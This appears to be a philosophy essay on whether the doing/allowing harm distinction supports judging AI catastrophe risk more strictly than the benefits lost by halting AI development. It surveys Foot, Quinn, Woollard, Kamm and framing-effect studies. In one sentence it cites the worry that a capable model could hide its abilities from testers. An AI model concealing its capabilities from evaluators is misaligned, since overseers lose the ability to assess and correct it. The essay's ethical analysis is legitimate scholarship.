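# Doing versus allowing harm: should imposed AI risk be judged more strictly than forgone benefits?

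## What is the claim, and which objection does it answer?

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A poisoner does harm because he is the source of the events that lead to the victim's death. Someone who watches a stranger drown, when throwing a rope would have saved him, allows harm because he fails to stop what was already killing the stranger. The asymmetry is the claim that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing an equal harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts and policies only by how good their outcomes are, reject this claim. Their opponents almost universally accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. If there were no such difference, nobody who lets doctors withhold treatment from a dying patient could object to their ending the same patient's life with an injection, and the failure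 of rich countries to save children from measles and malnutrition ought to cause an outcry.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because of a dispute over risk limits. A risk limit is a stated level or condition of risk beyond which an activity may not go ahead. Some people want a strict limit on the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and some conclude that only a halt would respect it. A halt here means a pause or ban on developing more capable AI systems, either adopted voluntarily by companies or enforced by governments. Critics answer that a halt would also lead to deaths. Dario Amodei (2026) expresses both worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", while building it too fast "is reckless". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building it. If the asymmetry holds and applies here, the risk imposed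 by building AI should be judged more strictly than the benefits forgone by not building it.

Events in late 2026 made the question pressing. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns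 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The case for a strict limit

The worry behind limiting AI risk is that developers may soon build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Unless developers give those machines goals compatible with human welfare, the machines may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) takes that danger as a premise and asks how much of the risk anyone is morally permitted to take.

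Häggström begins with a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save the family in the back seat five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver because nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, hadn't asked the people he would put at risk. He grants, however, that GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving five minutes.

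The limit cannot be zero, since even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. A limit of one in a million, applied to the risk of killing eight billion people, would still allow 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not rest his case on that calculation, because decision theorists have long disagreed about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, which he calls a "Faust parameter". Aaronson's own is 2%, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Häggström declines to give a figure but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

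He also warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model is allowed to carry a 2% chance of causing extinction, and the chances are independent, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance drops below one half at the 35th release, and releases from several companies count toward the total.

Estimates this far apart point to deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can give a probability that informed people would accept. This makes a numerical limit hard to apply, so Häggström would instead put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to show before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks they cannot do so with current tests, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and because a capable enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. Outsiders are even less able to show that the risk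 is small, because they may not see all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the nonprofit's evaluators had found most informative.

### The symmetry objection

The taxi case is persuasive largely because only five minutes are at stake. Suppose instead that one of the passengers is dying and the only hospital is across the canal. Declining the jump is then no longer the obvious choice, and a passenger would want to know how long the patient has and whether the bridge will come down soon.

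In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity is in something like this second taxi. He compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which writers who want AI development stopped often use, because a roulette player risks death for next to nothing. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers a good chance of many healthy years. Refusing surgery is also a gamble, and whether it is the better one depends on the odds, how much the patient stands to gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

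Bostrom compares ordinary mortality to an untreated disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and he expects superintelligent AI, if it goes well, to cure or prevent most of what kills them. It might also reduce other threats to civilisation, such as engineered pathogens and war. Both paths are therefore risky, and he rejects the idea that the choice is between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

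Comparing the number with Häggström's figure creates a difficulty for defenders of a strict limit. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and at 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die every 68 minutes. Someone who cares only about the expected outcome (the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), and counts only deaths among people now alive, would have to approve a release with that risk if it brought a cure for most causes of death forward by one day.

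Bostrom goes much further, using a model of life expectancy to argue that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The argument counts the interests of people who already exist but leaves out future generations, whose loss is a large part of what many people fear about extinction. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and adds that anyone judging the best timeline overall must also consider other important factors.

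Most doubts about his figures don't defeat the symmetry objection, though. A forgone benefit is a good, including rescue from an existing danger, that people miss because something is built later or not at all. A woman who dies of a cancer that AI would have cured two years earlier loses her life, just as someone killed by an AI system does. Nobody knows how many such deaths would result from a halt, and nobody knows the chance that AI ends in disaster. The objector says that if a grave and uncertain loss is enough to forbid building, it should also be enough to forbid halting. A rule that forbids both is useless, and a rule applied only to building looks like a prejudice in favour of the way things are.

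One response is to dispute the quantities, for example by arguing that the chance of disaster may be higher than Bostrom's readers suppose, or that narrower AI systems could deliver most of the medicine. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, rejects Bostrom's conclusion but agrees that one should consider both the pros and the cons of an action. This kind of response accepts the objector's method of weighing harms against benefits but disputes the amounts. The doing/allowing distinction supports a different response, which would still have force if the expected deaths on each side were equal.

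The surgery analogy is open to challenge because a patient who chooses surgery risks her own life, while an AI company risks everyone's. Bostrom himself points out that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an early launch, and the young and comfortable a later one. A closer comparison might be a surgeon who operates on a whole ward without asking, because the patients' average life expectancy will go up.

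### What counts as doing

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the philosopher Philippa Foot's account of the distinction, which depends on how an agent relates to a sequence of events that ends in harm. An agent who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. An agent who removes a barrier that would have stopped it, or fails to step in, allows harm. This classification doesn't settle whether the agent acted wrongly, since killing in self-defence is sometimes permissible and parents who let their children starve do something appalling.

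Three other distinctions are easy to mistake for this one, and each mistake leads to a bad argument about AI.

Whether someone does harm or merely allows it doesn't depend on whether they intend it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed that person unintentionally. A man who leaves a child to drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. Hardly any AI developer intends a catastrophe, but that doesn't mean a developer could at worst allow one.

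Doing harm is also not the same as acting. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and so does harm without taking any action. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor rings an attorney to cancel a regular payment, and a child who depended on it starves. The phone call is an action, yet the benefactor seems only to let the child die. Philosophers dispute both cases. But if the distinction between doing and allowing does differ from the one between acting and not acting, a halt does not count as doing harm merely because a government has to pass laws and inspect data centres to bring it about. Likewise, a company that leaves a dangerous system running is not excused merely because it did nothing new.

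Finally, whether someone does harm or allows it does not depend on how probable the harm is. Raising the chance of a harm can seem milder than doing harm because the harm may never happen. But if a poisoner adds small doses to someone's meals, knowing the victim has a 20% chance of surviving, and the victim dies, the poisoner has killed them. Conversely, the only person able to water a houseplant can make its death certain by neglecting it, yet still merely lets it die. So if a developer's act would otherwise count as doing harm, it does not become allowing harm because disaster is unlikely. Whether a low probability makes the act easier to justify is a separate question.

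### The reply, as an argument

The reply to the symmetry objection is deontological because it appeals to duties as well as outcomes.

1. Doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing an equal harm.
2. The same goes for risk: raising other people's chance of harm needs a stronger justification than leaving them exposed to an equal chance that they already face.
3. The people whom AI development puts at risk have not consented to it.
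4. Developing more capable AI raises their chance of harm, whereas halting development leaves them exposed to dangers they already face.
5. A risk limit may reflect moral differences of this kind.
6. Therefore a risk limit may demand a stronger justification for building AI than for forgoing its benefits.

The first premise concerns only what it takes to justify harm. Warren Quinn, who defended the distinction in 1989, compared our right against the police entering our homes with our right against ordinary citizens doing so. The right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, the worse wrong. In the same way, an unjustified failure to rescue may be as bad as an unjustified killing, even though killing is much harder to justify.

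How much more is open. Many deontologists think of the rule against doing harm as a constraint, a moral rule against a kind of act that can hold even when breaking it would have the better outcome. Under threshold deontology, constraints hold until the stakes pass some level and then give way, which matters for AI because the stakes are enormous whichever way the choice goes. A simpler device is a harm multiplier, k, the number of times more heavily a harm done counts than an equal harm allowed. If building AI would cause H expected deaths and avert B, the consequentialist who counts deaths builds when B is greater than H. Someone who accepts a multiplier builds only when

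B > k × H.

With the multiplier k set at 10, the release with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has to avert 80,000 deaths. That is about eleven hours of ordinary mortality, so the multiplier changes little. But a one-in-ten chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and building would then have to avert more than eight billion, which is more than everyone alive. At that level of risk, a modest asymmetry is enough to rule out building, at least when only the deaths of existing people count.

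The second premise extends the argument from causing harm to imposing risk, which means raising other people's chance of harm. Suppose a company releases a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong. The company has harmed nobody if we judge the release ex post, by what actually happens to people. But if we judge it ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, the release made everyone worse off in one respect, and perhaps better off overall if the model was also likely to lead to cures. A defender of the premise has to say which judgement matters without ruling out ordinary activities such as driving, which also impose risk on others.

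The third premise mentions consent because consent can remove a complaint that would otherwise stand, as it does for the heart patient who signs the form. A critic who accepts the asymmetry is most likely to dispute the fourth premise. An AI system that causes a disaster may do so through its own behaviour or through a criminal's misuse of it, and the developer can then claim to have removed a barrier at most. A government that enforces a halt stops willing people from building something that might have saved others, which looks more like holding back a rescuer than standing by. The fifth premise extends the argument from personal morality to public rules. Although a private citizen may have no general duty to rescue strangers at great sacrifice, a government has wide duties to protect its people from disease as well as from reckless companies. It cannot excuse preventable deaths merely by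 saying that it did not cause them.

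## Why might doing harm be harder to justify than allowing it?

The reply to the symmetry objection depends on its first premise, that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing an equal harm. Most people accept this in practice. Philippa Foot, quoted in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, remarked that nobody equates murdering someone for the price of a winter coat with keeping back a donation to Oxfam. But the premise is puzzling, because whether someone kills a stranger or lets him die, the stranger is dead and would have lived if that person had behaved differently.

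Fiona Woollard defends the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but admits in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that insisting on this can look like a fetish for clean hands. She also explains that if killing were as easy to justify as letting die is now, people could kill to protect their personal projects. If letting die were instead as hard to justify as killing is now, everyone would have to sacrifice far more for people in need.

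### Injury and aid

The modern debate began when Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared cases in which the numbers are the same but most people's judgements differ. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit of a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In another, the driver of a runaway tram can avoid five men working on one track only by steering onto a track where one man is working. In both cases, acting would save five people and kill one, yet people think the driver should steer and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the man. Similarly, doctors may withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply in order to save five who need a fifth each, but they may not kill someone to make a life-saving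 serum from his body.

Catholic moralists explained such judgements by intention. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver's plan would still succeed if the workman survived. Foot had once found this convincing, but changed her mind because of another hospital case. Doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient they can't move. His death would only be a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. This is the closest of Foot's cases to AI development, where a catastrophe would be an unwanted side effect of work that might cure people.

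Foot's own explanation distinguishes negative duties, which require people not to injure others, from positive duties, which require people to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The doctors with the scarce drug are choosing whom to aid, so they should aid the larger number. But the judge, the makers of the serum and the makers of the gas would each injure one person to aid others, and Foot holds that the duty not to injure is generally stricter. Even the strictest duty of aid is less strict, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children. She leaves open whether a large enough benefit could ever justify the injury.

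In later papers she connected these duties with her account of harmful sequences. A person can initiate a sequence, as an arsonist does, or sustain one, for example by pouring petrol on a dying fire. Either act interferes with the existing course of events and so infringes a negative right, which is a right against interference. Someone who enables a sequence by removing a barrier, or who declines to prevent it, infringes at most a positive right to goods or services.

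Warren Quinn described a case that is difficult for this account. A man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. He has let the neighbour die, although no deadly sequence seems to have been under way when he left. Woollard concludes that the sequence must be independent of the agent's behaviour in some suitable sense, and that when it starts doesn't matter. That sense is hard to state, because even in ordinary cases of allowing harm, the victim would have been fine if the agent had acted differently.

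Even if someone supplies the definition, Foot's argument has a deeper gap. It relies on the intuition that negative rights are stronger than positive ones. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012), cites Alastair Norcross's suspicion that this intuition just comes from the belief that killing is worse than letting die. If so, the intuition can't be a reason for the belief.

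### A say over one's own body

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and tried to explain why by appealing to rights. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes the central passage, about a person trapped on a road whom rescuers would have to run over to reach others in time.

Suppose killing and letting die are morally equivalent. The rescuers may then destroy the trapped man's body whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose. When he stands to lose more, they must leave him alone, but only for that reason. His own say over his body makes no difference in either case. So his body isn't his in any interesting moral sense, and as Quinn puts it, "seems rather to belong to the human community". Quinn concludes that something belongs to a person only if his say over it "can override the greater needs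 of others".

The right Quinn has in mind protects people from being harmed *unless they wish it*. Without that exception, harming someone at his own request would be just as wrong, and he would again have no special say in whether he is harmed.

Quinn also had to rule out a morality in which positive rights are stronger than negative ones, which he thought incoherent. If people had to kill two to save one, the two would then be in mortal danger, and their combined right to be rescued would outweigh the right of the one. Alan Strudler and David Wasserman dispute this step. Frances Howard-Snyder made a more damaging criticism in the 2002 version of *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, arguing that even if people need some protected area in which their wishes prevail, Quinn hasn't shown that negative rights must define it. One could instead give children's rights precedence over adults', or rights concerning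 the upper half of the body precedence over rights concerning the lower half. Those rules would be silly, but Howard-Snyder saw nothing in Quinn's argument that favours his rule over them.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, bases her answer on where one person's domain ends and another's begins. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who can't move. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. He drives on, and Victor dies. In the other version, the boulder is blocking Bob's road. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls downhill and kills Victor. Both times the choice is between Bob's life and Victor's, but most people think Bob is allowed to drive past and not to push the boulder.

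Woollard explains the difference by separating the events that make up a harmful sequence from its background conditions. That a boulder is rolling down a hill is the sort of fact that can be part of the sequence. That no wall stands in its way is normally just a condition. When Bob pushes, an unbroken chain of such positive facts runs from his behaviour to Victor's body. When he drives past, Bob's only relevance to the death is that his car was *not* in the boulder's path. (Woollard adds special rules for people who remove a barrier, which depend on whose barrier it was.)

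Woollard then distinguishes two ways of imposing on someone. Bob imposes causally on Victor if his behaviour changes something that belongs to Victor. Victor would impose normatively on Bob if Victor's need obliged Bob to make his car or his body available to Victor. Woollard argues that a thing belongs to someone only if that person has some protection against both. If others may damage my car, or I must lend it out, whenever that is for the best, then we own it in common. The rule against doing harm protects against causal imposition, and the permission to allow harm protects against normative imposition.

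This also explains why protecting only the upper half of the body would be inadequate. A person's authority must cover everything that belongs to him and nothing that belongs to other people. A bystander who keeps a spare umbrella to himself in a rainstorm does not infringe another person's authority over his body. If the person caught in the rain had as strong a right against the bystander's inaction as against an assault, his authority would extend to the bystander's arm and umbrella, and the bystander would lose some of his own authority over them.

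Woollard accepts that these protections have limits. A car still belongs to its owner even if he must use it to take a heart-attack victim to hospital, and people's ears belong to them even though any passer-by's voice makes their eardrums vibrate. But she insists that recognising someone's authority over what belongs to them would be lip service if that authority "melts away when something important is at stake". She develops the same argument in her book *Doing and allowing harm* (2015).

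Woollard says her argument is conditional: if anything genuinely belongs to us, some version of the asymmetry must hold. A determined consequentialist can answer that people should control their own bodies because this usually works out best, and only to the extent that it does. Woollard thinks few people will be comfortable with that answer once they see that it makes their bodies a common resource. She is probably right, but their discomfort alone doesn't show that the consequentialist is wrong.

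The permission to allow harm is more open to objection than the rule against doing it. Liu asks why the burden of having to throw a life preserver to drowning people isn't balanced by the benefit of having one thrown to you. Liu puts the question to Kai Draper, who bases the strength of negative rights on the value of autonomy, but it applies to Woollard too. She answers that a body permanently on call for the greater good would no longer serve its owner's purposes. This is an argument against a limitless duty to help, but a much weaker one against a duty that rarely applies and saves many lives when it does.

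### What the victim had without the agent

According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim against an agent to what they have independently of that agent's current efforts than to what they would have only with the agent's help. A swimmer whom a passer-by lets drown loses only life he would have had with the passer-by's help, whereas if the passer-by had held his head under water, he would have lost life he had without that help.

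Kamm adds that preventing a death means interfering with the person who must do the saving. Suppose two drivers each wreck a car against a tree, one to avoid running over a pedestrian and the other to rescue a pedestrian from some other danger. The damage to the cars may be identical, but the first driver accepts it to avoid imposing on the pedestrian first, while in the rescue the pedestrian, by needing help, imposes first on the driver. Kamm accepts that some killings share both features with letting die and are morally equivalent to it. She therefore thinks the moral weight comes from these features, not from the word "killing".

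Samuel Scheffler's 2004 defence of the distinction between doing and allowing starts from the fact that people hold themselves and each other to moral requirements. To do this, a person must see it as their task to regulate their own conduct in light of reasons. Regulating one's conduct is something one does, not something one merely allows to happen, so anyone who takes morality seriously already gives special importance to what they do. This defence doesn't depend on any particular analysis of the distinction.

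Scheffler still has to show that this importance belongs in the content of the rules. A morality that required only that everyone use their opportunities to bring about the best outcome would treat each agent as an instrument and assess conduct by its results alone. But people who hold each other responsible think that wrongdoers merit blame whether or not blaming them would have good results. Scheffler concludes that nobody can stably combine holding people responsible with a purely instrumental view of agency.

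The argument doesn't show how much harder doing harm is to justify. Scheffler claims only that we must make "some distinction of this kind". A consequentialist might also accept that each of us has a special responsibility for our own conduct, but reply that our conduct includes our decisions not to help. Woollard makes a similarly general case in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*. She argues that even stating a nonconsequentialist theory requires distinguishing respecting a value from promoting it, so anyone who holds such a theory needs the asymmetry or some replacement for it.

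### Two drownings in a bathtub

The best-known attack on the asymmetry is a pair of cases James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom meaning to do the same, finds the boy unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels made the cases as alike as he could except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Smith seems no worse than Jones. He inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Ordinary killings must then be worse for some other reason, such as the killer's motives.

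As Quinn points out, the asymmetry concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is, so Rachels measured the wrong thing. Jones has no justification, because he could have lifted the child out without any sacrifice and didn't because he wanted the child dead. The asymmetry appears only when the agent has a serious reason. If jumping into a river to save someone would kill you, you may let him drown, but you may not push him in to save your own life. Disputes about AI are like this case because people on both sides have serious reasons, including other people's lives.

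Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the asymmetry, objects that Rachels's inference assumes a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere, as if each feature of an act added a fixed amount to its moral status. Kagan calls this the additive assumption and asks why the features should combine by addition and not by multiplication or in some other way. Suppose the excuse for letting someone die grows in proportion to the sacrifice a rescue would have required. Jones's rescue would have required none, so he has no excuse, but the difference between doing and allowing could still be decisive for Bob. Kagan also points out that comparing matched pairs can support either side. Bob's two encounters with the boulder are as well matched as the two drownings, and they suggest the opposite conclusion.

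Others doubt that the two drownings are quite equal. Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill the wrongdoer if that would bring the child back to life, and thinks it would be for Smith but not for Jones. Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man, who finds the boy drowning and kills him anyway, and judges him worse than both. Richard Trammell suspects that the malice in both cases hides any other difference, just as green persimmon juice would hide the difference between two wines. These replies defend the asymmetry against a counterexample but do not establish it. Woollard concedes that matched cases can at most show that people treat the distinction as important, and experiments on such judgements raise further doubts.

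In a variant of the tram case that is harder to dismiss, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a bystander at a switch who must either kill one person or let five die. Many people think the bystander may turn the tram, although Thomson later decided that they were wrong. Derek Parfit took such cases to show that it makes no difference whom a threat was already heading towards. Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were equally bad, the bystander could toss a coin, but clearly he must leave the switch alone.

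A single harm multiplier k cannot express the asymmetry in a way that fits these verdicts, because k must be below 5 if the bystander may kill one to save five, and at least 5 if the judge may not. A multiplier is therefore a simplification at best, and the right value for one kind of choice may be wrong for another.

### Bennett's analysis

Jonathan Bennett objected that once we understand what separates doing harm from allowing it, we can see that the difference doesn't matter. On his account, doing harm means making one of the few movements that would lead to it, while allowing harm means not making one of the few that would prevent it. If you pour salt on a slug, most other things you could have done would have left it alive. If you leave it in the path of a car, it would still have died if you had done almost anything else. Bennett found it obvious that this difference has no moral weight.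 He suggested that people think killing is worse than letting die only because killing is usually easier to avoid. When the two are equally hard to avoid and everything else is equal, he saw no moral difference between them.

Bennett also objected to a test based on whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been temporarily unable to act. The test seems more promising because nobody blames a sleeping man for a drowning. But a man who is awake and watching can prevent the drowning, and Bennett argued that only confused thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like having had nothing to do with it.

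Much of the resistance to Bennett concerns his analysis of the distinction between doing and allowing. In one case, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill if Henry keeps perfectly still. Any movement would prevent this. Because most ways of moving would have saved Bill, Bennett has to class Henry's stillness with killing, though to most people it looks like letting Bill die. In another case, a motion detector sets off the bomb if Henry moves, and he waves his arm. Bennett's analysis wrongly counts this as allowing Bill's death, because most other ways of moving would also have set off the bomb.

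Howard-Snyder added the case of an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a colleague stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of the other things Sassan could have done would also have ended in Victor's death, but Sassan plainly killed him. The case is a problem for Bennett's account, and also for a company that defends a dangerous release by saying that a competitor would have made it anyway. The competitor's readiness may bear on whether the release was justified, but it doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it.

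Woollard instead denies that Bennett's difference is trivial, because a duty to make one specific movement takes over a person's body for someone else's purposes, while a duty to avoid a few movements leaves him free to do nearly anything else. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* she adds that people can't keep track of every harmful consequence of their behaviour, and need only respond to those with some feature that makes them easy to notice. This second point is little help to a government considering a halt, which knows that people may die because of the delay.

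### When the victims are also the beneficiaries

In nearly all these cases, one person suffers for the sake of others. Bob gets to hospital because Victor dies. A risk from AI to everyone is different because the people a catastrophe would kill are largely the same people the technology might cure.

Foot describes a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while leading a party out. Floodwater is rising behind him, and his companions can escape only by blowing him out with dynamite. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown with the rest, and Foot thinks they may use the dynamite because there is "no serious conflict of interests". If his head is outside, rescuers will free him in due course, so the conflict is real. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient with a fatal disease puts everyone in the position of the man whose head is inside, who will die anyway. But that man loses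 only a few minutes of life, while a healthy twenty-year-old killed by an AI system may lose sixty years. Foot's contrast between injury and aid therefore keeps its full force for people whose prospects AI makes worse, and has less force for those whose prospects it improves.

Quinn's wording doesn't seem to fit cases where the victims are also among the beneficiaries, because he speaks of the greater needs of *others*, and here the needs are partly the victim's own. His underlying idea still applies. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will makes a decision that was hers to make, even if the operation would lengthen her life. Woollard similarly holds that ending a patient's life against their wishes would be an imposition even if death were in their interest, whereas ending it for the patient's own sake, when they want to die, isn't the sort of imposition that the asymmetry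 forbids. So this defence still holds when victims and beneficiaries are the same, but people exposed to the risk must object that someone else decided for them, not simply that they were sacrificed for strangers. That objection is only as strong as the claim that they didn't agree.

Kamm's point also applies within a single life. Suppose a woman can expect forty more years without advanced AI. With it, she has a 10% chance of dying at once and a 90% chance of living another sixty years. By taking the gamble, she loses four expected years that she would have had anyway (10% of forty) and gains eighteen that only the developers' work makes possible (90% of the extra twenty). If she is choosing for herself, she has every reason to subtract the loss from the gain, which leaves her fourteen years ahead. If a company is choosing for her, then on Kamm's account she has a stronger claim against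 the company to the four years than to the eighteen. If each year lost counts more than 4.5 times as much as each year gained, the company may not go ahead. But it would be strange to apply that weighting if the woman were fully informed and wanted the gamble.

Scheffler's argument is unaffected, because it concerns the agent's relation to his own conduct and doesn't depend on who gains or loses. For the same reason, a regulator can't use it to determine how much benefit would be enough.

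Liu's own defence of the asymmetry is that killing someone involves three evils: the loss of a life, the loss of the victim's authority over it, and unjust interference with that authority. Letting someone die involves only the two losses. Liu regards interference as an evil even when the victim loses nothing. For example, a neuroscientist who tries to control your mind with a radio device wrongs you even if the device fails. Liu thinks a consequentialist can accept this by counting the interference among the bad things an act produces. However, counting evils this way seems to rely on the addition that Kagan questioned, and it shows only that doing harm is somewhat harder to justify than allowing it. Liu leaves open whether killing one person needs more justification than letting five die. Liu also holds that only an intentional action can interfere unjustly with someone, so the defence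 may not cover a developer who releases a risky model without aiming at anyone.

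## Can the intuitions behind the distinction be trusted?

Much of the evidence for the asymmetry comes from verdicts about particular cases, such as Foot's judge and Bob's boulder. These verdicts are poor evidence if rewording the cases would reverse them. Psychologists have tested such judgements for decades, and some philosophers think the results discredit the distinction between doing and allowing harm altogether.

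### Lives saved and lives lost

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, 72% chose the sure option. A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

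Kahneman and Tversky explained this by proposing that people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They play safe to secure a gain but gamble to avoid a loss. The word "saved" prompts them to start from a world where all 600 die, so that 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" makes them start from a world where all 600 live. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo 2018) describes a related finding that people demand more money for giving up a knee than for not getting back one they have already lost.

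Tamara Horowitz argued in 1998 that people call an outcome doing harm when they see it as a loss from some reference point, and allowing harm when they see it as a missed gain. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded more broadly that moral intuitions that shift with the wording or order of the cases are too unreliable to justify anything without independent support.

If Horowitz is right, the reply to the symmetry objection is doubtful. Deaths during a halt look like missed gains if the baseline is today's mortality, and like losses if it is a future in which the cures arrive on schedule. Bostrom's complaint about the "risk-free baseline" is partly about this choice. Consequentialists have an advantage because the count of expected deaths is the same under either wording.

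The usual framing effect is smaller than the one in the disease problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.50 when different people read different wordings, meaning that the two groups' average judgements differed by half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to 0.22. With an effect that size, a random reader of the favourable wording would judge more favourably than a random reader of the other wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

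Wording can also change how strongly people hold a moral judgment without reversing it. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo 2024) describes an experiment by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill about a bystander who can turn a runaway tram. People agreed more strongly with turning it when the question was worded in terms of saving five people rather than killing one, but they judged it permissible under both wordings.

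Frances Kamm argues that the distinction does not reduce to one between losses and gains. In her example, you are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, because a plague of poisonous snakes will reach the town in a few hours and kill everyone unprotected. You will be too late unless you drive over a healthy man who is blocking the road. He and the five all stand to lose lives they now have, so nobody's death is merely a missed gain, yet killing him still seems wrong. This is a good answer to Horowitz but a weaker one to Sinnott-Armstrong, who can ask how stable the intuition about this case is.

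Kamm also thinks the disease problem misleads people. The disease is what kills people under every programme, so whoever picks one only allows deaths, and careful readers should see this whatever the wording. Colombo objects that Kamm can call one description correct only because she already holds a theory that doing harm means intruding on what belongs to someone else. Intuitions about cases were supposed to support such theories, so a theory can't be used to decide which intuitions to trust.

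Colombo suggests that people who read about 400 deaths see the sure option as doing harm and gamble to avoid it. If so, the experiment doesn't explain the distinction away, because people were relying on it, though clumsily. Colombo finds this a more reasonable explanation than Kahneman and Tversky's, because the choice is a moral one about other people's lives. But the results are consistent with both explanations, and people read that 400 "will die", with no mention of killing.

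### Omission bias

A second body of research concerns omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm through inaction to equal or lesser harm through action. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a vaccination experiment the two researchers ran in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and the researchers asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which participants would still vaccinate.

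Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any rate below 10. Most answered well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance would tolerate about 5 on average. They counted a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from the flu, so the harm multiplier k was roughly 2. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine, which no finite multiplier can represent.

This looks like a mistake, even to someone who accepts the asymmetry. The same child faces both risks, so the parent isn't sacrificing one child for another, and vaccinating for the child's own sake is hardly the kind of imposition that Woollard condemns in defending the distinction. The people in this experiment seem to have applied a rule about harming others to a case where the reasons for the rule don't apply.

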